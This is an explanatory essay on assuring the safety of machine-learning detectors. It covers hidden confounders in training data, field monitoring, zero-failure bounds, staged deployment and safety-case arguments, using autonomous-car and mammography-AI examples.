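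To find out how common such differences are, Mackenzie and colleagues collected the header data that mammography machines write into each image file. Across 498 UK machines, each model ran between two and seven versions of the workstation software. Manufacturers also stored their image-processing settings in different fields, so a team that wants a single "processing version" column has to build it separately for each manufacturer.

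### Why detectors of unfamiliar inputs can miss a confounder

Many monitoring systems look for inputs unlike those in the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. Such a detector can flag snow if the training data contained none. It has little to detect in the firmware example, because the training data contained many images from both firmware versions, with and without pedestrians. Each image from the road resembles training images, and only the link between firmware and pedestrians has changed.

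The totals look familiar too. This table compares the original test with the mixed fleet, assuming for simplicity that half the images contain a pedestrian in both cases:

| | Test data | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Images from firmware B | 50% | 50% |
| Images in which the network reports a pedestrian | 49.0% | 47.5% |
| Pedestrians missed | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| False alarms on empty images | 2.8% | 5.5% |

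The misses more than double and the false alarms nearly double, but these increases largely cancel in the number of reports. An engineer who monitors only the inputs and the network's answers would see the first two rows but not the last two, which require knowing whether a pedestrian was there.

*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) illustrates the difference with a network that predicts gender from photographs. If everyone in the training data has black hair, the network's confidence drops on photographs of people with gray hair. If hair color tracks gender in the training data and the link is reversed in the test data, the network gives the opposite answer, even though every hair color appeared in training.

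A confounder can also make an unfamiliar object look familiar to a model. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) gives the example of a bird classifier that has learned to associate water with waterbirds, and so can confidently identify a boat on water as a waterbird. A detector that flags low-confidence predictions would not flag the boat. The study found that spurious correlations in training data made such inputs considerably harder to detect.

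Monitoring the distribution of outputs is still worthwhile. In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023) compared an AI tool's scores at four US centers with a reference distribution. The correlations ranged from 0.975 to 0.998. The team proposes triggering an alert when the correlation is low. This method doesn't require diagnoses and would probably have caught the fourfold rise in recalls, but it can miss errors that cancel each other out, as in the pedestrian table.

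### Delayed labels and second sensors

In medicine, it can take years to learn whether a diagnosis was correct. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed women for up to 39 months in a retrospective study to find cancers that screening had missed. They then ran Google's mammography system on new mammograms at 12 sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024, without influencing anyone's care. The researchers used the system's recall rate as a stand-in for outcomes they did not yet have.

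After about two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the system's threshold on data from 2016. A newer scanner model partly explained the high recall rates. It had produced only 4% of the mammograms in the retrospective study, where the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

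In this documented case, a condition that was scarce in the data caused trouble in the field, but the case does not show confounding. The trial did not isolate the scanner's effect, because the human readers' habits and the mix of patients had also changed. It also did not test whether scanner model had correlated with cancer in the training data. When the researchers used a comparable definition of cancer, the AUC was 0.98 in both the retrospective and the silent study. Losing a shortcut would normally make the system worse at ranking patients, so the unchanged AUC fits a general rise in the scores better.

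The recall rate was a useful proxy because the error was in a direction that was easy to see. A fall in sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, would have been much harder to see because the silent study's 9,266 cases included only 73 cancers that screening found. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes roughly 150 to 200 such cancers for each group of patients.

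A second sensor can often give a car a provisional label within seconds. If the lidar tracks a person-sized object and the camera network detects nothing, the car can save the clip for someone to check. The lidar does not depend on the camera's firmware, so it is not especially likely to miss the same pedestrians. It would help less with a factor that affects both sensors, such as heavy spray from a truck.

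Calculations about redundancy also depend on whether failures share causes. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the whole system misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000, and showing this by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops.

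If a hidden factor makes two of the sensors fail together once in 1,000 encounters, the system's failure rate is about 90 times the estimate. A joint failure that rare also has a 37% chance of not occurring in 1,000 encounters, so the team could easily have no sign of it. Werling and colleagues call independence an assumption of a first analysis, and field logs are one of the few ways to check it.

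### Robotaxis and school buses

A failure of Waymo's robotaxis shows how the loop works and some of its weaknesses. In September 2025, one of the company's driverless cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through field monitoring, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

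In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and traced it to a software release from August. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and direct it to move. Waymo installed a correction in stages between November 5 and 17, then recalled the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

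The school district in Austin, Texas, had separate evidence from cameras on its buses. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 violations and that they continued after the December recall. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to a preliminary National Transportation Safety Board report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). From the bus, this looked like the earlier violations, but a person's wrong answer had contributed to it.

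In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents came after the correction was fully installed. These incidents show that the problem continued, but they don't prove that the correction had no effect, since the period after it was much longer than the period before and people had started watching for violations.

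None of these accounts shows confounding. In its filing, Waymo attributes the behavior to a change in prediction software, leaves the form's "cause" field blank, and does not say whether its pre-release tests had included similar encounters with school buses. Waymo later worked with the district on tests to better understand the lighting patterns of stop arms, according to School Bus Fleet. This suggests the company wanted data it did not have, but not that a misleading correlation in the old data caused the violations.

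### What a run without failures can show

A period with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the chance of failure in each trial is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 pedestrian encounters without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a run this long without a miss would happen less than 5% of the time.

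The same calculation works for distance. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) uses it to calculate how far robotaxis must drive without a collision to show that they match human drivers. If the collision rate is constant, the required distance is 2.996 times the average distance between human collisions. For a benchmark of one collision every 3.85 million km, that is about 11.5 million km.

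In an October 2025 document, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet would cover the required 11.5 million km in under four weeks. But a system twice as safe as the benchmark has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a collision. If the fleet has one collision, the required distance rises to about 18.3 million km.

The bound counts a scraped bumper the same as a fatal crash. Jäger and colleagues calculate that robotaxis in San Francisco would need about 92,000 miles without causing a crash to match human ride-hail drivers, or about 510,000 miles when counting only crashes with a meaningful risk of injury. They could not calculate a figure for fatal crashes because they had no human rate for comparison.

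A bound from monitoring describes only the software and conditions that produced the data. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, and the problem with stopping for school buses appeared with a software release the following month. On a strict reading, the mileage count would restart at every update. Companies can reasonably argue that some updates don't affect the relevant behavior, but the people who changed the prediction software presumably did not expect it to affect stops for school buses.

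The bound is most misleading when the confounder is rare. Suppose 1% of the fleet runs firmware A. Those cars then account for only about 115,000 of the 11.5 million collision-free kilometers, which supports a bound of one collision every 38,500 km for them, a hundred times weaker than the bound for the fleet. The company can calculate this weaker bound only if it logs the firmware version. Otherwise it has only the fleet bound, which may not hold for the cars running firmware A.

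de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, make a related distinction. They ask whether a risk assessment covers every relevant category of scenario, and whether it covers enough variation within each category. Their method can support a claim such as 95% certainty that the fatality rate is below one in ten million hours, but the calculation addresses only the variation within known categories.

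### Estimating the causes nobody has seen

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses a different question: how likely is the next failure to have a new cause? Suppose a fleet has logged 2,000 anomalies and engineers have traced each to one cause. Thirty of those causes have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next anomaly has a new cause is:

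30 / 2,000 = 1.5%

To see why, we can pick one anomaly from the log at random and treat it as if it had just arrived. Its cause is new to the rest of the log only if that cause occurred once, which is true of 30 of the 2,000 anomalies, or 1.5%. At that rate, if the fleet logs 500 anomalies a month, engineers should expect seven or eight with new causes in the next month.

The 1.5% is a share of future anomalies, not a number of causes. It could come from 150 unseen causes that each produce 0.01% of anomalies, or from 1,500 that each produce 0.001%. Either would leave about 30 causes that occurred once in a log of this size. One of the unseen causes could be far more dangerous than anything in the log, since the calculation ignores severity.

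Unlike the overlap between reviewers' lists, this estimate does not depend on what people can imagine, but it does depend on how they classify what they see. If engineers file ten of the one-off anomalies under "poor light" because they can't explain them, the estimate falls from 1.5% to 1%, even though nobody has learned anything. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian on the sidewalk and nothing happens, the failure may never enter the log. An update or a new city can also change the mix of causes, and then the old log is of little use for predicting the next anomaly.

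Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, proposes a simpler measure in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020). A surprise is a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the developers didn't know about. An ordinary software bug doesn't count, because the developers knew what they were supposed to build. Each time a safety driver takes over or a car behaves oddly, someone has to decide whether the cause was a surprise or an ordinary bug. The team then tracks the number of surprises per hour of driving.

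If surprises arrive every hour during testing, they will probably arrive about as often after release. If none has appeared in many thousands of hours, surprises are very unlikely to occur hourly. A rising rate can mean that the system has become worse or that the world has changed. Koopman stresses that the metric works only if people look for surprises, including by investigating near misses and odd behavior that did no harm.

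A low surprise rate can be hard to reduce further. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown causes, each of which produces a surprise once in 100 million km. Together they produce one every 100,000 km. A million kilometers of testing would reveal about ten surprises, nearly all with different causes, and correcting those causes would lower the surprise rate by only about 1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this pattern a heavy tail and warns that finding enough unknown hazards before release may be economically infeasible.

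### Field monitoring in ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios directly. For the unknown ones, they must use statistical testing to show that the risk is sufficiently low, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not give the number of hazardous scenarios or how often they occur, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

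Monitoring continues after release under Clause 13 of the standard. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how newly discovered problems go back into the earlier steps, where engineers identify triggering conditions and evaluate their risk. A firmware problem found this way would therefore lead to another analysis of the detector as well as a repair.

Under UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, companies attach safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it is evidence that a claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt. The carmaker could use the share of lidar-confirmed pedestrians that the camera network missed, calculated separately for each software version. An indicator for the whole fleet would be much less useful, because a problem in a small group of cars could disappear in the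 average.

### Combining earlier evidence with failure-free operation

The 3/n bound leaves out everything the team knew before release. Bayesian methods include it by starting from a prior distribution for the failure rate and updating it as the cars drive. Few engineers could defend a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least favorable result.

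Suppose the requirement for the pedestrian detector is at most one miss in 1,000 encounters, and the team is 80% confident before release that the rate is at most one in 10,000. In the least favorable case, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above one in 1,000. After n encounters without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets its requirement is:

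0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 1,730 encounters, compared with roughly 3,000 for the simple bound. With a prior confidence of 50%, it takes about 3,270, which is more than the simple bound requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that high prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible for an autonomous vehicle. But much of that confidence is likely to come from test results. If a confounder raised the test score, the team would count the same error twice, in the tests and in the prior.

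Newer versions of the method handle some complications of real fleets. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for trials that are not independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers failures that engineers cannot classify. If two failures occurred and each could be either of two kinds, the engineers calculate the confidence for every possible combination and keep the lowest.

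*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how much old evidence still counts when a system moves to a new setting. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting count as only about 120 in the new one, even though adverse scenarios are less common there (9% against 14%). A hidden factor could make even that figure too high. For example, a fleet with firmware A could move to a city with better weather and emptier streets and still fail to detect a larger share of pedestrians.

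### Learning before anyone is hurt

Monitoring may reveal an unrecorded confounder only after it has caused harm. Adding a metadata field for it after a collision doesn't help the person the car hit. The best way to address this is to deploy in stages, so that developers do most of their learning while failures are harmless or rare.

The first stage can be silent, as in the London mammography trial, where the excess recalls affected no patients. The carmaker could run its network in customers' cars without connecting it to the brakes, and use lidar to check its output. With firmware A, the network would miss about 20 pedestrians in a hundred encounters, instead of the five or so expected from the test results, and the team would discover the problem almost immediately. Later stages might use safety drivers, then a few dozen cars, then a few hundred.

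The failure bound can also be used to choose the size of each stage. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so another n trials would produce at most about three failures on average. A stage ten times as large could produce 30. Growing by small multiples therefore limits the possible harm, if the earlier stages included the same kinds of cars. A pilot of 100 cars should contain every firmware version the company intends to support, spread over several regions, because a pilot run only on firmware B can't measure how many pedestrians the network misses with firmware A.

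Staging cannot eliminate the risk. A silent system can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had braked, and a very rare cause may appear only when the fleet is large. The company therefore needs to decide in advance when it will restrict or stop operation. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that evidence of an underestimated risk must trigger a new evaluation and any necessary updates, and that the company should be able to ground the fleet in severe cases.

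Waymo has restricted its operations several times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that one of its empty cars drove into floodwater on a 40 mph road on April 20, 2026, and that the company stopped operating that same day at times and in places with a high risk of such flooding. That month it also restricted freeway driving after cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. It lifted the restriction after making changes, but in May seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again and began to resume it on June 25, after a software update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

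In the school bus case, however, the company refused the Austin school district's request to stop operating during the hours when children board and leave buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating if it has documented proof that its cars are breaking traffic rules. A company that sets those criteria before release, including how many similar violations it will tolerate and who can order a stop, doesn't have to work them out while its cars are still driving past school buses.

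## Writing the claim, its assumptions and the doubts against it

A company's criteria for stopping belong in its written safety argument, next to the claim about the data. The wording of that claim largely determines what evidence can support it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) cites an international standard that defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits both the value of some property and the uncertainty about that value. "We found no hidden confounders" doesn't meet this definition, because it omits how strong a hidden confounder could be and how sure the team is.

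### Four claims, from strongest to weakest

The carmaker could make any of these claims about its pedestrian data:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Absence: no unrecorded confounder exists | Nothing a team could realistically collect | One confounder, however weak |
| Bounded strength: none above a stated strength exists in a stated class | Randomized or paired test scenes, blind searches with a known hit rate | One confounder in that class above the limit |
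| Procedure: the team resolved every candidate from a stated procedure | A register of candidates with a result for each | A candidate without a result, or a skipped step |
| Tolerable risk: the remaining risk is tolerable under stated monitoring | Failure counts from a staged release, tests of the monitoring | Too many failures, or failures that the monitoring missed |

The claim that a dataset has no unrecorded confounders is almost certainly false of any real dataset. Thousands of things vary during collection, and chance alone will link some of them weakly to the label. A single line in a firmware log that revealed one would be enough to refute the claim. Searching can't establish it either, since in the earlier example a search that found nothing only lowered the probability of a harmful confounder from 30% to 12.5%.

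The bounded claim needs a class of confounders that the team can describe without naming its members, such as "anything that stays the same throughout a filming session". This class includes the firmware, the lens and many things nobody has thought of. To bound the confounders' strength, a limit on their harm is more useful than a limit on their correlation. For example, the claim could state that no factor in the class lowers the detection rate below 90%.

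Paired scenes can test this claim because anything that stays the same in both takes can't indicate whether a pedestrian is there. If the team then compares detection rates between cars, the firmware A cars will stand out at 80% even if nobody knows what they have in common. The test only works if at least one of the cars has the harmful factor. If the factor affects 5% of the fleet, a random sample of 40 cars has a 13% chance of including no affected cars, and a sample of 60 has just under a 5% chance.

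An assessor can check the procedure claim more easily than the others because it is about what the team did. But for the same reason, a team could satisfy it with a list of only weather and road type, resolving every entry without ever considering the firmware. The claim therefore has to state who proposed candidates, what records they read and when. If a confounder that was never on the list turns up later, the claim is still true, but the procedure was too weak.

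Only the claim of tolerable risk is directly about harm. It allows confounders to exist, as long as the company notices their effects in time. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) divides this kind of claim into two parts. Sufficiency means the system meets its requirements if the assumptions hold, and resilience means it still meets them if the assumptions fail, including for reasons nobody foresaw. The paper combines the two using the law of total probability.

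Suppose there is a 12.5% chance of a harmful unrecorded confounder. Without one, the risk has a 99% chance of being tolerable. With one, monitoring has a 60% chance of keeping it tolerable. The overall chance is:

0.875 × 0.99 + 0.125 × 0.60 = 94.1%

Without any monitoring it would be 86.6%. The 60% has to come from monitoring that can detect this kind of failure. In Herd, Zacchi and Burton's traffic-sign example, the resilience claim relies on detecting a violated assumption and switching the function off. For the firmware problem, checking the camera against lidar would detect the violation much better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs would.

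Each of the four claims implies less about the data than the one before, but the later claims don't follow from the earlier ones. A team can follow its procedure perfectly and still have an intolerable risk, and a detector can be safe even if the team skipped half the procedure. A good argument will probably combine several of the claims.

### A short argument for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the carmaker has recovered its firmware records, collected new data with equal numbers of pedestrian and empty images from each version, and retrained the network. It wants to run the network silently in 300 customers' cars, without connecting it to the brakes. The argument could look like this, with invented results:

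- Top claim: the training and test data are good enough to begin silent operation in cars with firmware A or B.
  - Firmware claim: the firmware version no longer predicts the label. Evidence: an audit of the new data found a utility below 0.001 bits.
  - Session claim: no factor that stays constant throughout a session lowers the detection rate below 90%. Evidence: in 200 paired scenes from each of 60 randomly chosen cars, the lowest rate for any car was 94%.
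  - Candidate claim: the team has resolved each of the 43 candidates from its fault tree and expert review, or given it a named owner. Evidence: the register shows 40 resolved and three open.
  - Monitoring claim: the team will learn of a miss rate above 10% on either firmware version before anyone depends on the network. Evidence: in a trial, engineers disabled the network's pedestrian output in ten cars, and the weekly lidar comparison identified all ten.
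- Assumptions:
  - Customers' cars run only firmware A or B. The software department checks this before every update.
  - Hired walkers look enough like other pedestrians for the paired scenes to be informative. The head of testing compares the two groups in ordinary footage.

The defeaters that remain open go into a separate table:

| Open doubt | Claim it weakens | Owner | What would close it |
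|---|---|---|---|
| Windshield dirt may have tracked the label in older images | Candidate | Head of data collection | Retrain without the older images and compare |
| Annotators may have missed people in dark frames | Candidate | Labeling manager | Relabel a random sample of dark frames |
| All the hired walkers wore reflective vests | Candidate | Film crew manager | Film 500 pairs without vests |
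| Lidar and camera may miss the same people in heavy spray | Monitoring | Sensor engineer | Have people review random clips from wet roads |
| An unnamed factor may affect fewer than one car in 20 | Session | Safety manager | Nothing before release; small stages limit the harm |

Each owner needs the authority to act on the doubt. The sensor engineer can order a review of wet-road clips, but could not stop the software department from releasing a firmware C. If a doubt is assigned to "the team", everyone can reasonably assume that someone else is looking into it.

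The first three doubts can stay open during silent operation, because a miss harms nobody, but they should be resolved before the network controls the brakes. The candidate claim would then have to drop the words "or given it a named owner". The vests would probably be the most urgent problem, because the paired scenes can't separate them from pedestrians.

The last row is the doubt about factors that nobody has named. Unlike the other doubts, no test listed beside it would resolve it. But the sample of 60 cars lets us estimate how large it is, which is more useful to the person approving the release than a general warning about unknown factors.

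### Where published methods put the doubts

Safety engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram in which claims, called goals, connect to the reasoning and evidence that support them. In one approach, engineers keep this diagram for the safety argument and write a separate confidence argument about whether each step deserves belief. They mark a link with an assurance claim point, which refers the reader to the confidence argument for that link. In the pedestrian example, the link between the paired scenes and the session claim would lead to evidence that the team chose the 60 cars at random. Separating the two arguments makes the main one much easier to read, but it can also move the most serious doubt about the data to a document that the person approving the release may never open.

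GSN also allows counterclaims. A reviewer can attach "the paired scenes don't represent people without vests" to the session claim and give the counterclaim its own evidence. The author must answer the counterclaim, weaken the claim or leave the claim visibly disputed. Counterclaims suit specific objections better than unnamed factors. "There may be a confounder we haven't thought of" applies to every claim about every dataset, so a reader would learn very little from a diagram full of such boxes.

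In eliminative argumentation, a team lists reasons why a claim might be false, called defeaters, and gains confidence in the claim by eliminating them. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes a version by Goodenough and colleagues that reports the number of eliminated defeaters out of the total. If a team has eliminated three of five, the confidence is written as 3/5. This does not mean 60% confidence, because the ratio only counts defeaters, and one that remains could matter more than the three that are gone.

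The ratio can fall when a team discovers an unrecorded confounder. A team that lists five factors and eliminates all of them scores 5/5. If someone then thinks of the firmware, the score falls to 5/6, although the team now knows more. A manager who rewards high scores would give people a reason not to look for more defeaters. The team should report how it compiled the list along with the ratio.

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also requires authors to search for defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), which builds on that method, distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which firmware A cars missed 20% of pedestrians. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as the fact that all the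 walkers wore vests. An unnamed confounder can only be an undercutting defeater, because nobody can produce evidence of effects they haven't noticed.

Bloomfield and colleagues list "the case is incomplete" as a possible source of doubt, and suggest writing a counter-case to try to refute the claim. They also held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters. For the pedestrian data, a reviewer might begin a counter-case with "this network recognizes something about late filming" and look for supporting facts. The reviewer would then have a good reason to compare filming dates with firmware updates.

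Some doubts remain after this work. Assurance 2.0 calls them residual doubts, and somebody has to judge whether the risk they leave is acceptable. The unnamed factor in the pedestrian argument would be one. Recording it as a residual doubt means that nobody has to pretend it was eliminated or reject every dataset because of it. But the judgment that its risk is acceptable still needs support from facts such as the number of cars tested and the size of the first release.

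### Arguing that a concern is absent

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, offer a method that aims more ambitiously to demonstrate the absence of AI safety concerns, which they define as underlying problems specific to AI that may make a system less safe. A team using the method lists the concerns that apply, breaks each one down into goals, and writes requirements that are either met or not. The team then measures and corrects the system until the system meets them all.

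One example is a network for a driverless regional train that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. For the concern "inaccurate data labels", one requirement is that a human inspector has reviewed more than a chosen percentage of the labels. Another is that two copies of the network, one trained on accurate labels and one on deliberately corrupted labels, differ in performance by less than a threshold. "Absence" of the concern therefore means that the system has met these requirements, though some labels may still be wrong.

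The method works well for labels because a person can look at an image and see that its label is wrong. Checking a random sample gives an estimate of the error rate, even for kinds of error nobody predicted. Confounding is harder to detect by sampling because no single image shows it.

Schnitzer and colleagues face the same difficulty with "lack of robustness". They list conditions in which the network has to work, including sensor noise, bad weather and dust on the lens, and acknowledge that it is difficult to show such a list is complete. They therefore add a "counterfactual analysis" to look for unknown conditions that might reduce performance. Their goal is that this analysis "has shown no unknown weaknesses", but the requirement under that goal is only that the network scores above a threshold on the examples the analysis produced. A network could pass and still fail in a condition the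 analysis never generated, so the evidence about unlisted conditions falls short of the goal.

Another part of the method does cover factors nobody has named. To address the concern about synthetic images, Schnitzer and colleagues compare the network's performance on real and synthetic data, then compare its internal activity on each. Neither comparison requires knowing how the synthetic images differ from real ones. The carmaker could apply the first comparison to ordinary footage and paired scenes, and require the detection rates to differ by no more than a stated amount.

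Schnitzer and colleagues warn that the datasets being compared have to be similar in other respects, such as the share of images with each kind of weather. A team can match the datasets on weather, but it would need random assignment to balance factors it hasn't identified. With random assignment, the method could support the claim of bounded strength, but not the claim of absence. Schnitzer and colleagues also say that the method doesn't estimate how likely a system is to cause harm.

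### Discounting a measured recall

Recall, called the detection rate in earlier examples, is the share of real objects that a network detects. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* explains that failure rates from testing only approximate those in operation, because nobody fully knows how often each kind of input will occur. Some researchers try to account for this gap by lowering the measured recall.

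In an invented example, a network has a measured recall of 99.5% against a target of 98%. The team has small doubts about the labels and about how representative the data are, and wants to know whether the result still supports the claim.

Subjective Logic offers a way to include such doubts. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. If a network finds r objects and misses s, the usual formulas are:

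belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) considers a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. This gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008, because the sample is large. The researchers then add uncertainty by hand to reflect, for instance, how little they know about the dataset's quality. This is close to discounting confidence for an unnamed confounder.

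Herd and Burton use a rule for such discounts. They multiply belief and disbelief by the degree of trust in the data, and whatever this removes becomes uncertainty. To turn the result back into a single recall figure, they add half of the uncertainty to the belief, as if an unknown case had a 50% chance of success. Suppose the team in the example puts its trust in the labels at 99.5% and in representativeness at 99%. If the test set is very large, the rule gives:

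Combined trust: 0.995 × 0.99 = 0.98505

Belief: 0.98505 × 0.995 = 0.9801

Uncertainty: 1 − 0.98505 = 0.01495

Adjusted recall: 0.9801 + 0.5 × 0.01495 = 98.76%

This is still above the target, but the 95% interval extends down to about 96.3%, so the result no longer supports the claim. The interval is wide because the formulas treat an uncertainty of 0.015 like a sample of about 130 objects. More test images would not narrow it. Even with an unlimited number of images, the combined doubt about the data would have to fall from 1.5% to about 0.6% for the lower limit to reach 98%.

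Herd and Burton found the same sensitivity in a network that recognized 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The lower limit on recall was 95.6% when they accounted only for sample size. It fell to 94% when they also discounted for the network's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and to 70% when they further assumed that the dataset covered only 90% of the specified conditions.

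### An unrecorded confounder as a discount

A team could enter an unrecorded confounder in the same way, but it would have trouble choosing the number. It can have people check a random sample of labels and count the errors, but it has nothing to count for a factor no one has named.

In the firmware example, suppose the team had discounted its original 95.2% detection rate by 1% for unrecorded confounders. The estimate would have been 94.7%, with a lower limit of about 91%, but the actual rate in a firmware A fleet was 80%. The lower limit would have fallen to 80% only with a discount of about 7%, and the team would have had no particular reason to choose 7% without already knowing about the firmware.

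The discount also misrepresents the risk, because it produces a single range of plausible rates around one average, whereas a confounder tends to create separate possibilities. Suppose there is a 12.5% chance that the data contain a confounder as harmful as the firmware and that the fleet will have the unfavorable version. The detection rate is then 80% in that case and 95.2% otherwise. The average is 93.3%, which would meet a requirement of 90%, but hardly anyone would approve a braking system on that basis if there were a one-in-eight chance that it would miss one pedestrian in five. The argument should include the two possibilities separately.

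A confounder is one way for data to be unrepresentative, so a team that discounts for both may also count the same doubt twice. The opposite mistake, counting the same evidence more than once, is probably more dangerous. The same confounder can make recall, accuracy and calibration all look good, and a team that combines them as independent evidence would become more confident with each one. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations assume independent evidence and that real arguments often violate this assumption, for example when several metrics come from the same dataset.

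### The dispute over numerical confidence

Critics object that numbers like these have no foundation. While a recall of 99.5% comes from counting, a 99% trust in the data is usually somebody's opinion, and the formulas can make the result look more precise than its inputs. Nobody has a large collection of old safety arguments showing how often claims with a belief of 0.95 turned out to be true. Herd and Burton report that Denney and colleagues, who used Bayesian networks to calculate confidence, saw a problem with choosing starting probabilities from subjective judgment alone. Herd and Burton also write that empirical work still has to establish how well their own distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

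Assumptions can strongly affect the confidence calculated for a safety argument. Herd and colleagues worked through a small example in which they assigned full belief to each of the three pieces of evidence. The top claim still had an uncertainty of 0.14, because they had given each step between the evidence and the claim an uncertainty of 0.05. They chose that value to illustrate the method, and a different value would have changed the result even with the same evidence.

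Even a team that could calculate its confidence correctly would need to know how much confidence is enough. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic" and expect many teams to judge qualitatively whether a doubt is still significant. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *4.3 Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour* calls the required level a subjective judgment and gives its practical guidance as "To be determined". Few practitioners have adopted numerical methods. Herd and colleagues cite a study in which the main concern was the extra effort, together with too little guidance on producing and interpreting the numbers.

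Defenders reply that an engineer who leaves out the number still makes a judgment. Using the measured 99.5% unadjusted in a safety argument in effect means trusting the data completely, which is also an opinion and a less plausible one. Herd and Burton argue that single figures for recall or accuracy tend to be too optimistic for this reason. Subjective Logic also separates a lack of evidence from evidence of failure, which a single probability can't do. Herd and colleagues point out that a calculation lets a team find the weakest step in an argument and see how new evidence would change the result.

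The reply makes a convincing case for using numbers to compare steps and test assumptions, but a less convincing one for reporting 98.76% as the network's true recall. It also offers little help with a factor nobody has named, because any input for it is a guess. The carmaker can avoid guessing by running the calculation backward and reporting the most doubt about the data at which the claim still holds, which was about 0.6% in the recall example. An assessor can then ask the head of data collection to explain why trust in the data should be at least 99.4%, and reject the claim if the explanation isn't good enough.
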